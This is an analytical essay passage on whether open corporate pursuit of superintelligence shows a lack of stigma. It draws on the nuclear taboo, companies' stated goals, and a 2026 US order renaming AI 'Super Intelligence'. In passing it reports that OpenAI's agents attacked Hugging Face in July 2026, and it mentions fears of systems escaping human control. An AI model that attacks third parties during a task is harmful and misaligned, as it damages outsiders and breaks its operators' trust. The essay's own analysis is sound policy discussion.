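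The comparison with superintelligence, though, depends less on why the bombs stayed unused than on whether disapproval of using them was growing while presidents talked openly of doing so. Dulles's private complaints are good evidence that it was. Survey experiments on support for nuclear use suggest that the public may feel this disapproval less than leaders do today, but that is a separate question from whether it was growing in the 1950s.

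### What one case can show

Powerful people spoke openly about using nuclear weapons in 1955, and a taboo followed, so open talk of pursuing superintelligence today does not rule out that a stigma is forming. Individuals may also keep speaking openly after a norm has spread. In 1966 the retired Eisenhower still told an interviewer that "in sticky situations" one could use a proper kind of nuclear weapon (Papers Past, 1966).

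The nuclear case does not show that openness usually, or even often, ends in a taboo. A single case would leave the frequency very uncertain even if it had been chosen at random. Suppose an observer considers technologies that leaders openly favoured at first, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for the share that later became taboo. If the observer picked one of these technologies at random and found that it had become taboo, the average estimate of that share would rise from 1/2 to 2/3, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.16 to 0.99.

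Writers on AI chose nuclear weapons as an example because a taboo against using them eventually formed. They could probably have found such an example whether 5% or 95% of openly pursued technologies later became taboo, so this one shows little more than that it can happen.

Estimating *q* would require a list of the technologies that leaders openly favoured, including those nobody remembers as controversial. Tannenwald quotes a 1946 New Yorker report that the army wanted the new bombs to be as respected as "rockets, mines, incendiaries, and sixteen-inch shells". Many states have since banned anti-personnel mines, but rockets and naval shells are still ordinary weapons. She presents the nuclear taboo as an exception to a long tradition in which armies introduce a weapon and everyone comes to accept it. If she is right about the tradition, *q* is probably low for weapons.

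In the worked example, the nuclear case is a reason not to assume that the probability of open declarations would be near zero if a stigma were forming. It doesn't justify raising the starting probability that a stigma is forming.

### How far the comparison holds

Openness is evidence against a stigma only to the extent that a stigma would have kept the speaker quiet. American presidents had a strong reason to speak even if there was a stigma, because a nuclear threat deters only those who have heard it. *Containing the Atom*, an article on the tradition of non-use, suggests that Truman could not have denied considering the bomb in November 1950 without weakening the American deterrent. Companies also gain from publicity when they raise money and recruit. But a company could raise money for "advanced AI" without mentioning superintelligence, and its employees and customers can leave more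 easily than citizens can leave a country. A company that names superintelligence as its goal therefore gives better evidence than the presidents did that the people it depends on do not object. It is much weaker evidence about voters, on whom the company does not depend directly.

The companies' openness is also more telling than the presidents' because of the circumstances. Truman and Eisenhower were answering questions about a war that might get worse, and both described using nuclear weapons as terrible. Eisenhower said he could not predict what he would do. A company that publishes superintelligence as its goal is volunteering, in peacetime, a description of work it is already doing, and it has had time to choose a less provocative one.

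The most important difference is that the nuclear taboo covers using the bomb, not having it. The United States was open about both in the 1950s, and it is still open about having the bomb. That continued openness is the better precedent for superintelligence, since building superintelligence is more like building a bomb than dropping one. Giving up first use was also a relatively small sacrifice for the nuclear powers, which kept their weapons and their deterrent, whereas a company that stopped pursuing superintelligence would be abandoning its project. Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted newcomers while letting the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons.

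Today's openness is also less telling because nobody has built a superintelligence or seen the harm one could do. By 1950 the bomb had killed people in two cities, and Truman had halted further atomic attacks the day after Nagasaki, when he saw reports and photographs of the effects. Anyone who spoke casually about using it had to disregard known victims. A founder who announces superintelligence as a goal does not, so his openness does not reveal how he would speak after a disaster. Strauss, for example, confidently advocated nuclear testing before Bravo, but within a month of that test he was trying to calm the public.

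Reston found officials growing more comfortable with atomic weapons almost ten years after Hiroshima, and companies have been openly pursuing superintelligence for a much shorter time. The campaign against the bomb also had help that took years to build up, including a permanent UN forum and the support of the Soviet Union, which feared the American arsenal. A government that expected to lose the race to superintelligence would have a similar motive to discredit the technology, and the Soviet example suggests it could do so while continuing its own programme.

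## Which companies have declared superintelligence as their goal?

By late 2026 at least six companies had said they wanted to build or supply superintelligence: OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba and SoftBank. Executives often blur the difference between predicting superintelligence and making it a goal. OpenAI shows this difference best because its statements go back to 2023 and it has since changed both its wording and its conditions.

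### OpenAI turns towards superintelligence

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), chief executive Sam Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought that within ten years AI might exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They expected projects above some threshold of capability or computing power to eventually have to answer to a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with powers to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit annual growth in AI capability.

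The three founders did not quite say that superintelligence was OpenAI's goal, although The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* concluded that it was. But they did ask "why we are building this technology at all", and answered that it would lead to a much better world and that stopping it would be difficult and risky. This explanation suggests that they expected some readers to object. Two months earlier, an open letter had asked laboratories to pause, so the founders may also have been replying to actual critics.

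In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control superintelligence. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, admitted that nobody knew how to control it, and promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem. The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align superintelligence, or make it follow human intent. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, after both its leaders left.

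Altman started to treat AGI as a lesser milestone in late 2024. In September he wrote that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days", which Fortune (2024) noted could mean anything from five and a half to nearly fourteen years. In December, in remarks quoted by Time, he guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", and that superintelligence would come long after it.

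Altman made superintelligence an explicit aim a month later in *Reflections*, a blog post that VentureBeat (2025) dates to 5 January. He wrote that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI and was beginning to turn its aim "to superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He mentioned the need for "great care" but not inspectors or limits on growth. He admitted that the goal sounded like science fiction and "somewhat crazy to even talk about". He was preparing for ridicule, which is easier to live with than moral disapproval because it stops if the technology starts to work.

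Altman was more emphatic by June 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that OpenAI was "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. This time he said developers should first solve alignment, then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. Society would decide the "broad bounds" within which people could use it. He did not say who would check that alignment had been solved before developers moved to the second step.

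In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop better AI systems. It added that "obviously" nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to align and control it. That condition is strict, but it applies only to deployment, so a company could still build the system before knowing whether it could meet the condition.

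### The automated researcher

OpenAI had meanwhile begun to describe its goal differently. Asked during an October 2025 livestream when AGI would happen, Altman called the term "hugely overloaded" and said the goal was a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. The Decoder reported from the same event that the company was turning from an all-knowing intelligence to tools and a "personal AGI".

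Altman kept using the word "superintelligence" for several months. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that "early versions of true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported. He also said AI would need oversight comparable to the IAEA's role in nuclear power, according to the same magazine's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (2026). In April, OpenAI published a policy paper that defined superintelligence as AI able to outperform the smartest humans "even when they are assisted by AI", as quoted in Cyber Daily's *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI* (2026). This demanding definition becomes harder to meet as people's own AI tools improve.

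The word "superintelligence" then disappeared from OpenAI's main statements of its plans. On 8 June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, listed three goals in *Built for broad benefit* (2026): an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth, and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. On 6 September the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its halfway stage, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) kept March 2028 as the target for the full researcher, which would be able to set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026). The intern still needs supervision, and people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

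In 2023 OpenAI wanted an automated researcher to work on alignment, to help make superintelligence safe. It now wants one to advance deep learning as well, as a way of reaching superintelligence.

OpenAI's tone has changed even more than its wording. Altman's June 2025 essay opened with "the takeoff has started" and described the staff's gratitude for their work. Fifteen months later, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called for "extreme caution" and worried that no one was prepared for the consequences of a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. He said OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier, but in the next paragraph he denied that greatly accelerating the research was the right collective choice.

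Some of the 2023 conditions have returned too. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could help slow frontier development when needed. Pachocki also wants widely mandated safety bars for continued development, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. This is stricter than the November 2025 condition because it would apply before a system was finished. OpenAI admits that it does not know how to reach full RSI safely and promises to slow or stop development of any system it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Until someone else sets the bars, OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. Its figures suggest that restricting one model may do little to slow the company. In the week after new security rules in August 2026, computing allocated to its most advanced class of models fell by 59.2%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of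 the drop.

There are reasons to doubt that OpenAI dropped the word "superintelligence" to conceal its goal, which would be fairly strong evidence of a stigma. An automated researcher with a deadline is a more specific goal, and outsiders can more easily check whether OpenAI has reached it. Pachocki also wrote openly about machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". The June plan came out before OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July, so the company cannot have changed its language because of that scandal. OpenAI updated the website for the April policy paper the day after it published the June plan, and the site still began "As we move toward superintelligence". A company trying to hide the goal would probably have edited that page. Altman, at least, sounded no less keen after the attack. Fortune (2026) quoted him in late July calling the prospect "incredible,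 hugely positive, awesome for the world".

### Alibaba, SoftBank, xAI and the new laboratories

Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, presented a roadmap to artificial superintelligence at the company's cloud computing conference in September 2025. He treated AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. In the roadmap's three stages, AI first learns to reason from human writing, then uses tools to act on people's behalf, and finally learns directly from the physical world and improves itself until it surpasses humans. The stages are defined only by capability, with no criteria for when to stop.

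Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank, told shareholders in June 2024 that he believed he had been born to realise artificial superintelligence. A year later he said he wanted SoftBank to become the leading superintelligence platform provider within ten years. He describes superintelligence as ten thousand times smarter than humans. There is no agreed unit for "smarter", so no one could show whether a system had met that standard.

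Elon Musk's xAI is harder to classify. Musk often predicts digital superintelligence, but when he launched xAI in 2023, he said its purpose was to understand the true nature of the universe. That might require superintelligence, but xAI did not name it as its goal.

Other founders have started companies to build superintelligence. Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Reflection AI, started by two former Google DeepMind researchers, announced in March 2025 that it would build superintelligent autonomous systems, beginning with software that writes code. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build a superintelligence that learns from its own experience instead of human data. Meta and Microsoft both created divisions with "superintelligence" in their names in 2025. The word has also spread to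 companies with more specialised work. In *Import AI 480*, Jack Clark describes a science start-up called Physical Superintelligence that proved a conjecture in quantum physics. The company presumably thought the name would attract people.

| Company | Date | Wording of the goal | What superintelligence is | Condition attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2023 | "why we are building this technology at all" | AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI" | International inspection; perhaps a yearly limit on capability growth |
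| OpenAI | July 2023 | "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" | "AI systems much smarter than us" | New control methods and new institutions |
| SoftBank | June 2024 | Son was born to realise it | AI 10,000 times smarter than humans | None in the statement of the goal |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" | Not defined | Safety is part of the goal |
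| OpenAI | January 2025 | "superintelligence in the true sense of the word" | Tools that speed up science far beyond human ability | "Great care" |
| OpenAI | June 2025 | "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company" | Not defined | Solve alignment, then spread access |
| Meta | July 2025 | "personal superintelligence" | An aid to each person's own goals | A promise of rigour about risks |
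| Alibaba | September 2025 | Superintelligence is the ultimate goal, beyond AGI | AI that improves itself and surpasses humans | None in the three stages |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | No new goal; discusses "superintelligent systems" | Not defined | No deployment without alignment and control |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | "humanist superintelligence" | Advanced AI that serves people | Limits on autonomy |
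| OpenAI | April 2026 | "As we move toward superintelligence" | AI that outperforms the smartest humans, even with AI assistance | Policies to share the gains |
| OpenAI | June 2026 | "Build an automated AI researcher" | Word not used | Human control; an international body able to slow development |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | "an automated AI researcher by March of 2028" | Word not used | Slow or stop if safeguards are insufficient |

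### Why some companies avoid the word

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, usually uses the term "powerful AI". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an October 2024 essay that he found "AGI" imprecise and disliked its science-fiction associations and hype. He defined powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and imagined millions of copies working at once.

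A different definition is therefore only a small part of the explanation. A system that outperformed Nobel laureates in most fields would meet most of the usual definition of superintelligence, and many people would call it that. Anthropic's leaders also do not seem ashamed of the goal itself, since they have neither described something more modest nor avoided the word in public. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, put "superintelligence" in the headline of *Import AI 480*, an issue of his own newsletter, and wrote there of "an evocative taste of the singularity".

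House style, along with a little embarrassment, explains the pattern better than shame does. Amodei objected to sounding like science fiction, a problem Altman also acknowledged in January 2025, though he used the word "superintelligence" anyway. An executive can lose some standing by seeming like a fantasist, but that is different from being discredited for pursuing something people consider wrong. Shame would become a more likely explanation if Anthropic described its systems as less capable than it believed them to be, or if its staff stopped using the word even in personal writing.

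### Who the declarations are for

OpenAI used its July 2023 announcement partly to recruit "excellent ML researchers and engineers" (ML is machine learning), and urged those who had never worked on alignment to switch to it. Son was speaking to shareholders, and Wu to the developers and business customers who attend a cloud conference. People often join these audiences because they like the technology or expect to profit from it, so their applause is weak evidence of what voters think.

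Altman's 2025 essays had a wider audience. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from the pro-growth newsletter fasterplease, read the June essay as an attempt to persuade worried people that the change would be big but manageable. The blogger thezvi read it the same way in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, but objected because he thought things would not be fine by default. If this reading is right, Altman expected the public to be afraid of superintelligence and thought he could calm people without hiding that he was building it. He spent much more of the essay promising that life would go on than defending OpenAI's right to try.

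The April 2026 paper was for policymakers. OpenAI offered research grants of up to $100,000 and opened a workshop in Washington to discuss it. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that critics saw the proposals as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, pointed out that OpenAI was also under pressure from a coming stock market listing, so investors were probably reading too. The paper is better evidence than a recruitment notice that OpenAI did not expect its goal to cause disgust, because legislators can restrict the work and OpenAI would hardly have put the goal at the top of the page if it had expected them to be disgusted. The critics complained that OpenAI wanted to avoid regulation, which people can also say of a tobacco company or a taxi app, so they need not have thought that superintelligence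 is shameful.

The six companies' declarations are also not fully independent. Sutskever signed both of OpenAI's 2023 posts before he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and Microsoft and SoftBank are major investors in OpenAI. Four of the six are therefore connected through people or investment, and within that group it was already normal to name superintelligence as a goal. Alibaba is the most useful exception because it has different investors and answers to a different government. Wu evidently thought that neither would object.

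## Do names such as "safe", "personal" and "Super Intelligence" guard against stigma?

Three of the companies that named superintelligence as their goal qualified the word with an adjective. Sutskever's new laboratory promised "safe" superintelligence, Meta "personal" superintelligence and Microsoft "humanist" superintelligence. People rarely add a reassuring adjective to something nobody worries about, so these companies probably expected some resistance to the word alone. President Donald Trump evidently had no objection to it. In September 2026 he made "Super Intelligence" the US executive branch's official name for all AI because he thought it sounded better than "artificial intelligence".

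Names such as "safe", "personal" and "Super Intelligence" could be meant to head off stigma, but they could also be ordinary marketing or honest descriptions of different designs. What each company promised to give up is a useful clue to why it chose its name.

### Safe, personal and humanist

Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. "Safe" addresses the fear that people will lose control of a superintelligence. Sutskever told Bloomberg he meant "safe" as in nuclear safety, not as in "trust and safety", the industry's term for keeping abuse off websites. In their founding statement, the three promised to sell nothing before the superintelligence itself, so that product deadlines would not rush them. They also planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". They did not explain how to measure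 whether safety was ahead, and they appointed no outsider to check.

Forgoing products is a sacrifice for a company, but the founders' commitment to it has weakened. Gross left in mid-2025 and joined Meta. That November, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company might release its AI gradually after all. He argued partly on safety grounds, saying that aeroplanes and software became safer because people used them, found the faults and fixed them. If he is right, it was never clear that keeping everything in the laboratory until the end was the safe plan. Outsiders also could not judge the company's promise to keep safety ahead, because it had still not released a system for them to test.

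In his letter of July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg claimed that others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output". He said Meta would instead give everyone a personal superintelligence to help them reach their goals, make things and be better friends. The word "personal" therefore reassures people who are afraid of becoming useless or dependent. It does much less for those who fear extinction, because a superintelligence that nobody can control would be no safer if many people used it.

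Zuckerberg committed Meta to distributing superintelligence widely, but he also promised to be rigorous about the risks and careful about which models Meta would release openly. The promise of care was a retreat from his letter a year earlier, which had praised open-source AI. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would start using people's conversations with its AI to choose which ads they see. This didn't break his promises about superintelligence, but it made Meta's AI "personal" in a way he hadn't mentioned. The word evidently appeals to competitors too, since OpenAI now promises a "personal AGI".

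Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, published an essay on humanist superintelligence in November 2025. He wanted systems that always serve people and "tend towards the domain specific", and he rejected "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". The word "humanist", like "safe", addresses the fear of losing control. Suleyman admitted that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how we could contain or align something designed to keep getting smarter than us.

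His adjective comes closer than the other two to describing a design. Narrower systems with less autonomy should be easier to control but would also be less capable. One of his main examples was a medical superintelligence. In Bostrom's terms, a system that outperformed every doctor but could do little else would be only a domain-specific superintelligence. Microsoft may therefore be applying the word to something more modest than general superintelligence, whereas a company ashamed of the word would avoid it.

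In December, Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape human control. This was stricter than OpenAI's November condition, which applied only to deployment. But Microsoft would decide for itself when a system had become that dangerous. The promise also does little about the models that Microsoft sells but does not build, such as OpenAI's.

### The "clean bomb"

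Between 1956 and 1958, American officials tried to make the hydrogen bomb sound reassuring by calling it "clean". After the Castle Bravo test, fallout was the main public objection to nuclear testing. Most fallout comes from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, in which light atoms join together. Many designs surround the fusion fuel with uranium, which also splits and greatly increases both the blast and the fallout. Replacing that uranium with a material such as lead makes the bomb cleaner but weaker.

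In July 1956 Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, announced that the latest Pacific tests had shown how to concentrate a bomb's effect on its target with little widespread fallout. He called the results important "from a humanitarian aspect". The physicist Ralph Lapp thought it mad to call a hydrogen bomb humanitarian. The technical claim had some basis, since one device that the United States tested that month got about 95 per cent of its energy from fusion. But within days of the announcement the United States exploded another that got most of its energy from fission.

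Eisenhower seems to have believed at least part of the claim. In June 1957 three physicists from the weapons programme, including Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, told him that a few more years of testing could produce a bomb with almost no fallout, and two days later he repeated this to reporters. The argument suited weapons designers because it turned the complaint about fallout into a reason for more tests. Soviet scientists tried to refute it. Andrei Sakharov calculated in 1958 that even a perfectly clean bomb would eventually kill thousands of people per megaton, because its neutrons create radioactive carbon in the air.

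The campaign may have delayed a halt to testing, but not for long. Eisenhower planned to show a clean bomb to foreign observers in the summer of 1958, but his administration cancelled the demonstration. That August he offered to suspend tests, and in the autumn the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for almost three years. The taboo on using nuclear weapons also kept developing, though nobody can say whether it would have prevailed sooner if Strauss had never used the word "clean".

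Officials could not praise the "clean" bomb without conceding that other bombs were dirty, and the United States kept stockpiling those. Calling a superintelligence "safe" similarly implies that a less careful company might build an unsafe one. But "clean" could be measured by the share of a bomb's energy that came from fission, and Sakharov could use physics to argue against it. Critics of "safe", "personal" or "humanist" superintelligence have no comparable measure to dispute.

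### How "artificial" became "super"

At a summit in July 2025, Trump complained that he disliked anything artificial and asked for a new name for AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*. On the weekend of 19 September 2026, he polled his followers online about the name. He withdrew "Supreme Intelligence" because it was losing, which he blamed on its association with the Supreme Court, and asked them to choose between "Superior" and "Extreme", according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump rechristens artificial intelligence as ‘super intelligence’, dismisses AI risk concerns*.

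On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that he had settled on "super". He said all US documents would use the new term and hoped the rest of the world's would too. "It sounds much better. It is much better. And it's much more accurate," he said, as quoted in The Western Journal's *Trump Attempts to Officially Give AI a New 'Much More Accurate' Name* (2026). He added, "Let's see if I have any power." The leaders who spoke after him kept saying "artificial intelligence", Borenstein (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. In the same passage of the speech, Trump mocked people who warn that AI will kill everyone. He said they had also warned about global warming, then renamed it climate change when it failed to arrive. He therefore understood that people sometimes rename an unpopular cause to rescue it.

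Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", a week after the speech. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy papers, as far as the law permits. According to the full text in Hindustan Times, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting. Agencies do not have to change existing regulations, contracts, grants or historical documents.

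The order uses "Super Intelligence" to mean only the technologies that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), that definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This presumably includes spam filters. The firm concludes that the order changes the government's vocabulary but not the scope of federal law. It also expects some trouble if federal documents stop matching the terms in state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programmes.

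The definition may be temporary. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to submit draft legislation with a new federal definition that reflects the capabilities described in the order's opening section. That section claims today's best systems amplify human ingenuity and make previously impossible things possible, but not that they outperform people. Even a definition that followed it closely could therefore fall well short of superintelligence in the usual sense.

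The 60 days ran out on 28 November. It is unclear whether Kratsios met the deadline, because the order requires him to submit the draft to the president but does not require anyone to publish it. Trump posted about the name that same day, but news reports of what he posted do not mention a draft.

### Enforcing a word

Trump's order includes no penalty and binds only the executive branch. He tried to extend its reach through social media, posting on 8 October that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" Arab News' *Trump says anyone who does not call AI ‘super intelligence’* points out that he did not say what would happen to them. The White House itself had not stopped using the older term, according to an Axios report relayed by Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House*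 (2026). The web page for the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) about the order had a menu link reading "Lead the World in AI".

On 28 November he complained that the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial". He claimed that Paul Atkins, who chairs the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory" (the post is in Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*). Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details.

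The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes what the SEC could do. It has some authority to define terms and to tell listed companies that a similar term would mislead investors. Its staff could also issue guidance and question companies whose filings use the old name. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it under the First Amendment as compelled speech. These powers concern companies and their investors, so they seem unlikely to apply to a television presenter.

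Some agencies have complied. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary AI standards, has announced that it is updating its communications, according to Wiley Rein. Outside the federal government, adoption has been mixed. Elon Musk promised on 4 October to change the name of SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, to SpaceXSI, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, suggested calling data centres "superintelligence factories", according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI to be ‘SpaceXSI’*. But Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to use only "artificial intelligence".

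According to the Russian report *Альтман отказался переименовывать OpenAI в OpenSI* (2026), Altman declined to rename OpenAI to OpenSI. He thought the new term described current systems more accurately, but he doubted that the public would adopt it and did not expect it to make the technology less frightening. He would benefit if a new name could calm people, which makes his doubt somewhat more credible.

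Academics also criticized the name. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who called it "just marketing", and the ethicist Simon Coghlan, who thought it exaggerated what current AI can do. Litt (2026), in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, argued that people already put too much emphasis on AI's intelligence and too little on its artifice.

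Political opponents were harsher. After the November post, the former Republican congressman Adam Kinzinger wrote that he would "immediately disregard" anything said by a person who used the phrase, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*. This works like a stigma, because Kinzinger thinks less of people for using the phrase. But he objects to their siding with Trump, and an engineer who was building a superintelligence and called it "AI" would not have offended him.

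### Was the aim to repair AI's image?

The White House said the new name was more accurate. Officials wrote that it "conveys the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today" and that the old one implied mere imitation, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. Trump said at a launch event that he did not want to hear "artificial" because the technology was "very powerful".

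Journalists mostly gave a different reason for the label. Hindustan Times reported that Trump wanted to change increasingly negative perceptions of AI, after a nationwide backlash over electricity prices and jobs. It cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. An Axios article, *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026), described the label as part of an effort to "shift the narrative". Bloomberg called it an attempt to repair AI's public image.

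The dates partly support them. Trump already disliked the word "artificial" in July 2025 but did little about it for fourteen months. In the meantime, the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%, according to The Western Journal. He signed the order hours after a White House lunch with technology executives about AI's risks, on the same day that he and several of them agreed to a voluntary safety accord. He probably wanted a new name because he disliked the old one, but acted when he did because of the backlash against AI.

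If the order was meant to improve AI's image, it had not obviously done so by late November. Bloomberg wrote that voters had made their unfavourable view of AI clear in the midterm elections, five weeks after the signing. This is a weak test of whether renaming can work, because five weeks is short and few people outside the government had adopted the name.

### The same word as a problem and as a cure

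The companies and the White House disagree about which word is the problem. Sutskever and Suleyman treated "superintelligence" as frightening and added an adjective to make it acceptable. Trump said "artificial" made the technology sound fake and proposed replacing it with "super".

Sutskever and Trump probably understood the word differently. To Sutskever, superintelligence is Bostrom's concept, and such a system might escape human control. In ordinary speech, "super" is just praise. Trump's shortlist of "Supreme", "Superior" and "Extreme" suggests that he wanted a flattering name and had no particular interest in the technical term. If he had been trying to take the word "superintelligence" away from the people warning about it, he probably wouldn't have offered the public "Extreme Intelligence" first.

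Trump's choice is still evidence that he and his staff did not expect the word to disgust voters. He wanted to make an unpopular technology more popular, and they picked the name that many campaigners use for the thing they most want to prohibit. The executives around him all know the older meaning, but it seems that none of them talked him out of it. Nobody in the White House seems to have been as nervous as the officials who played down the atomic bomb's radiation deaths in 1945.

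### Pre-emption, marketing or design?

A company may call its goal "safe" or "personal" superintelligence to deflect disapproval, but this explanation requires some disapproval to deflect. The name could also be marketing, since a company may want to look better than its competitors whether or not there is a stigma. If the adjective describes a real design, the company should be giving something up because of it, and outsiders should eventually be able to see the difference.

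In June 2024, Safe Superintelligence had the strongest case that its name reflected a real difference from other laboratories, because it was giving up the revenue they earned from chatbots. That case is weaker now that Sutskever is considering earlier releases. Microsoft's proposed limits would be a real difference if its engineers kept to them when a competitor's more autonomous system was selling better. Meta's "personal" looks most like marketing, because Zuckerberg used it to contrast Meta with its competitors, and the word describes who would use the system without restricting what the system could do.

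The timing of Suleyman's essay doesn't settle whether stigma prompted it. He published it about two weeks after thousands of people, including prominent scientists, had signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, so a sceptic could reasonably see it as a response to them. It also came nine days after Microsoft announced a new agreement with OpenAI that left Microsoft free to pursue AGI on its own. Any company entering that race late would want to explain how it differed from the leaders, whether or not anyone disapproved of the race. Suleyman would probably have published the essay that autumn either way, though he might have chosen a different adjective for superintelligence.

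The adjectives could still prevent a stigma, even if nobody planned it. If people come to believe that superintelligence can be either safe or unsafe, they can disapprove only of the unsafe kind, and the pursuit itself stays respectable. This is probably the most effective way for a name to protect the goal. The example of the clean bomb suggests that it has limits, because critics of nuclear weapons did not object only to the dirty ones.

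There is little evidence that any of this has happened to superintelligence so far. Testing for it would take something like a survey experiment, in which some respondents judged a company building "superintelligence" and others judged one building "safe superintelligence". The pre-emption reading requires the second group to think much better of the company because of the adjective. If both groups gave the same answers, the adjective would have no effect on how people judged the company.

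The US renaming is a poor example of trying to prevent a stigma against superintelligence, even if the press is right about its purpose. The backlash that Hindustan Times described was about electricity bills, jobs and data centres, which people can resent without having heard of superintelligence, and Trump was defending the whole AI industry.

An earlier US renaming had more to do with attitudes to danger. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Carvao (2025) argues that this marked a real move from reducing long-term risks towards speed and competitiveness. The new name dropped "safety" at a time when private founders were adding "safe" to the name of the goal that the institute was meant to check.

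### What official use of the term can no longer show

Before September 2026, if an American official spoke of building superintelligence, that was evidence of the government's aims, because there were easier ways to refer to ordinary AI. Since the order, agencies have had to call any AI "Super Intelligence", so the term alone is no longer evidence of those aims. For example, a tax office that buys AI software to sort its post should now announce a "Super Intelligence" contract.

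The term's appearance in a federal document is no longer useful evidence, because it is about equally likely under every reading. Suppose that 95% of federal AI documents will use the new term if the government is pursuing superintelligence, and 95% will use it if the government is not. (These numbers, like those in the worked example, are invented.) The ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so finding the term in a document should not change anyone's view. A researcher who counted official mentions of "super intelligence" would find a huge increase after 29 September 2026 and could easily mistake it for a change of policy.

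The same caution applies to some companies. Musk's decision to rename SpaceXAI is weak evidence of a new goal, because he was adopting the president's vocabulary. A listed company that writes "Super Intelligence" in its filings may only be trying to avoid a letter from the SEC. The caution doesn't apply to OpenAI's use of "superintelligence" in 2023 and 2025, because nobody was asking it to use the word then.

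Polls will also need more care, because a respondent who says in 2027 that "super intelligence" should be banned might mean a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, or the chatbot on their phone. Legislators face a similar problem, because Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence uses the word in its older sense. To find out whether the US government is pursuing superintelligence, researchers will have to look at what officials fund and what abilities they ask for, rather than what they call it.

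## Does the argument "if we don't build it, someone worse will" concede a norm?

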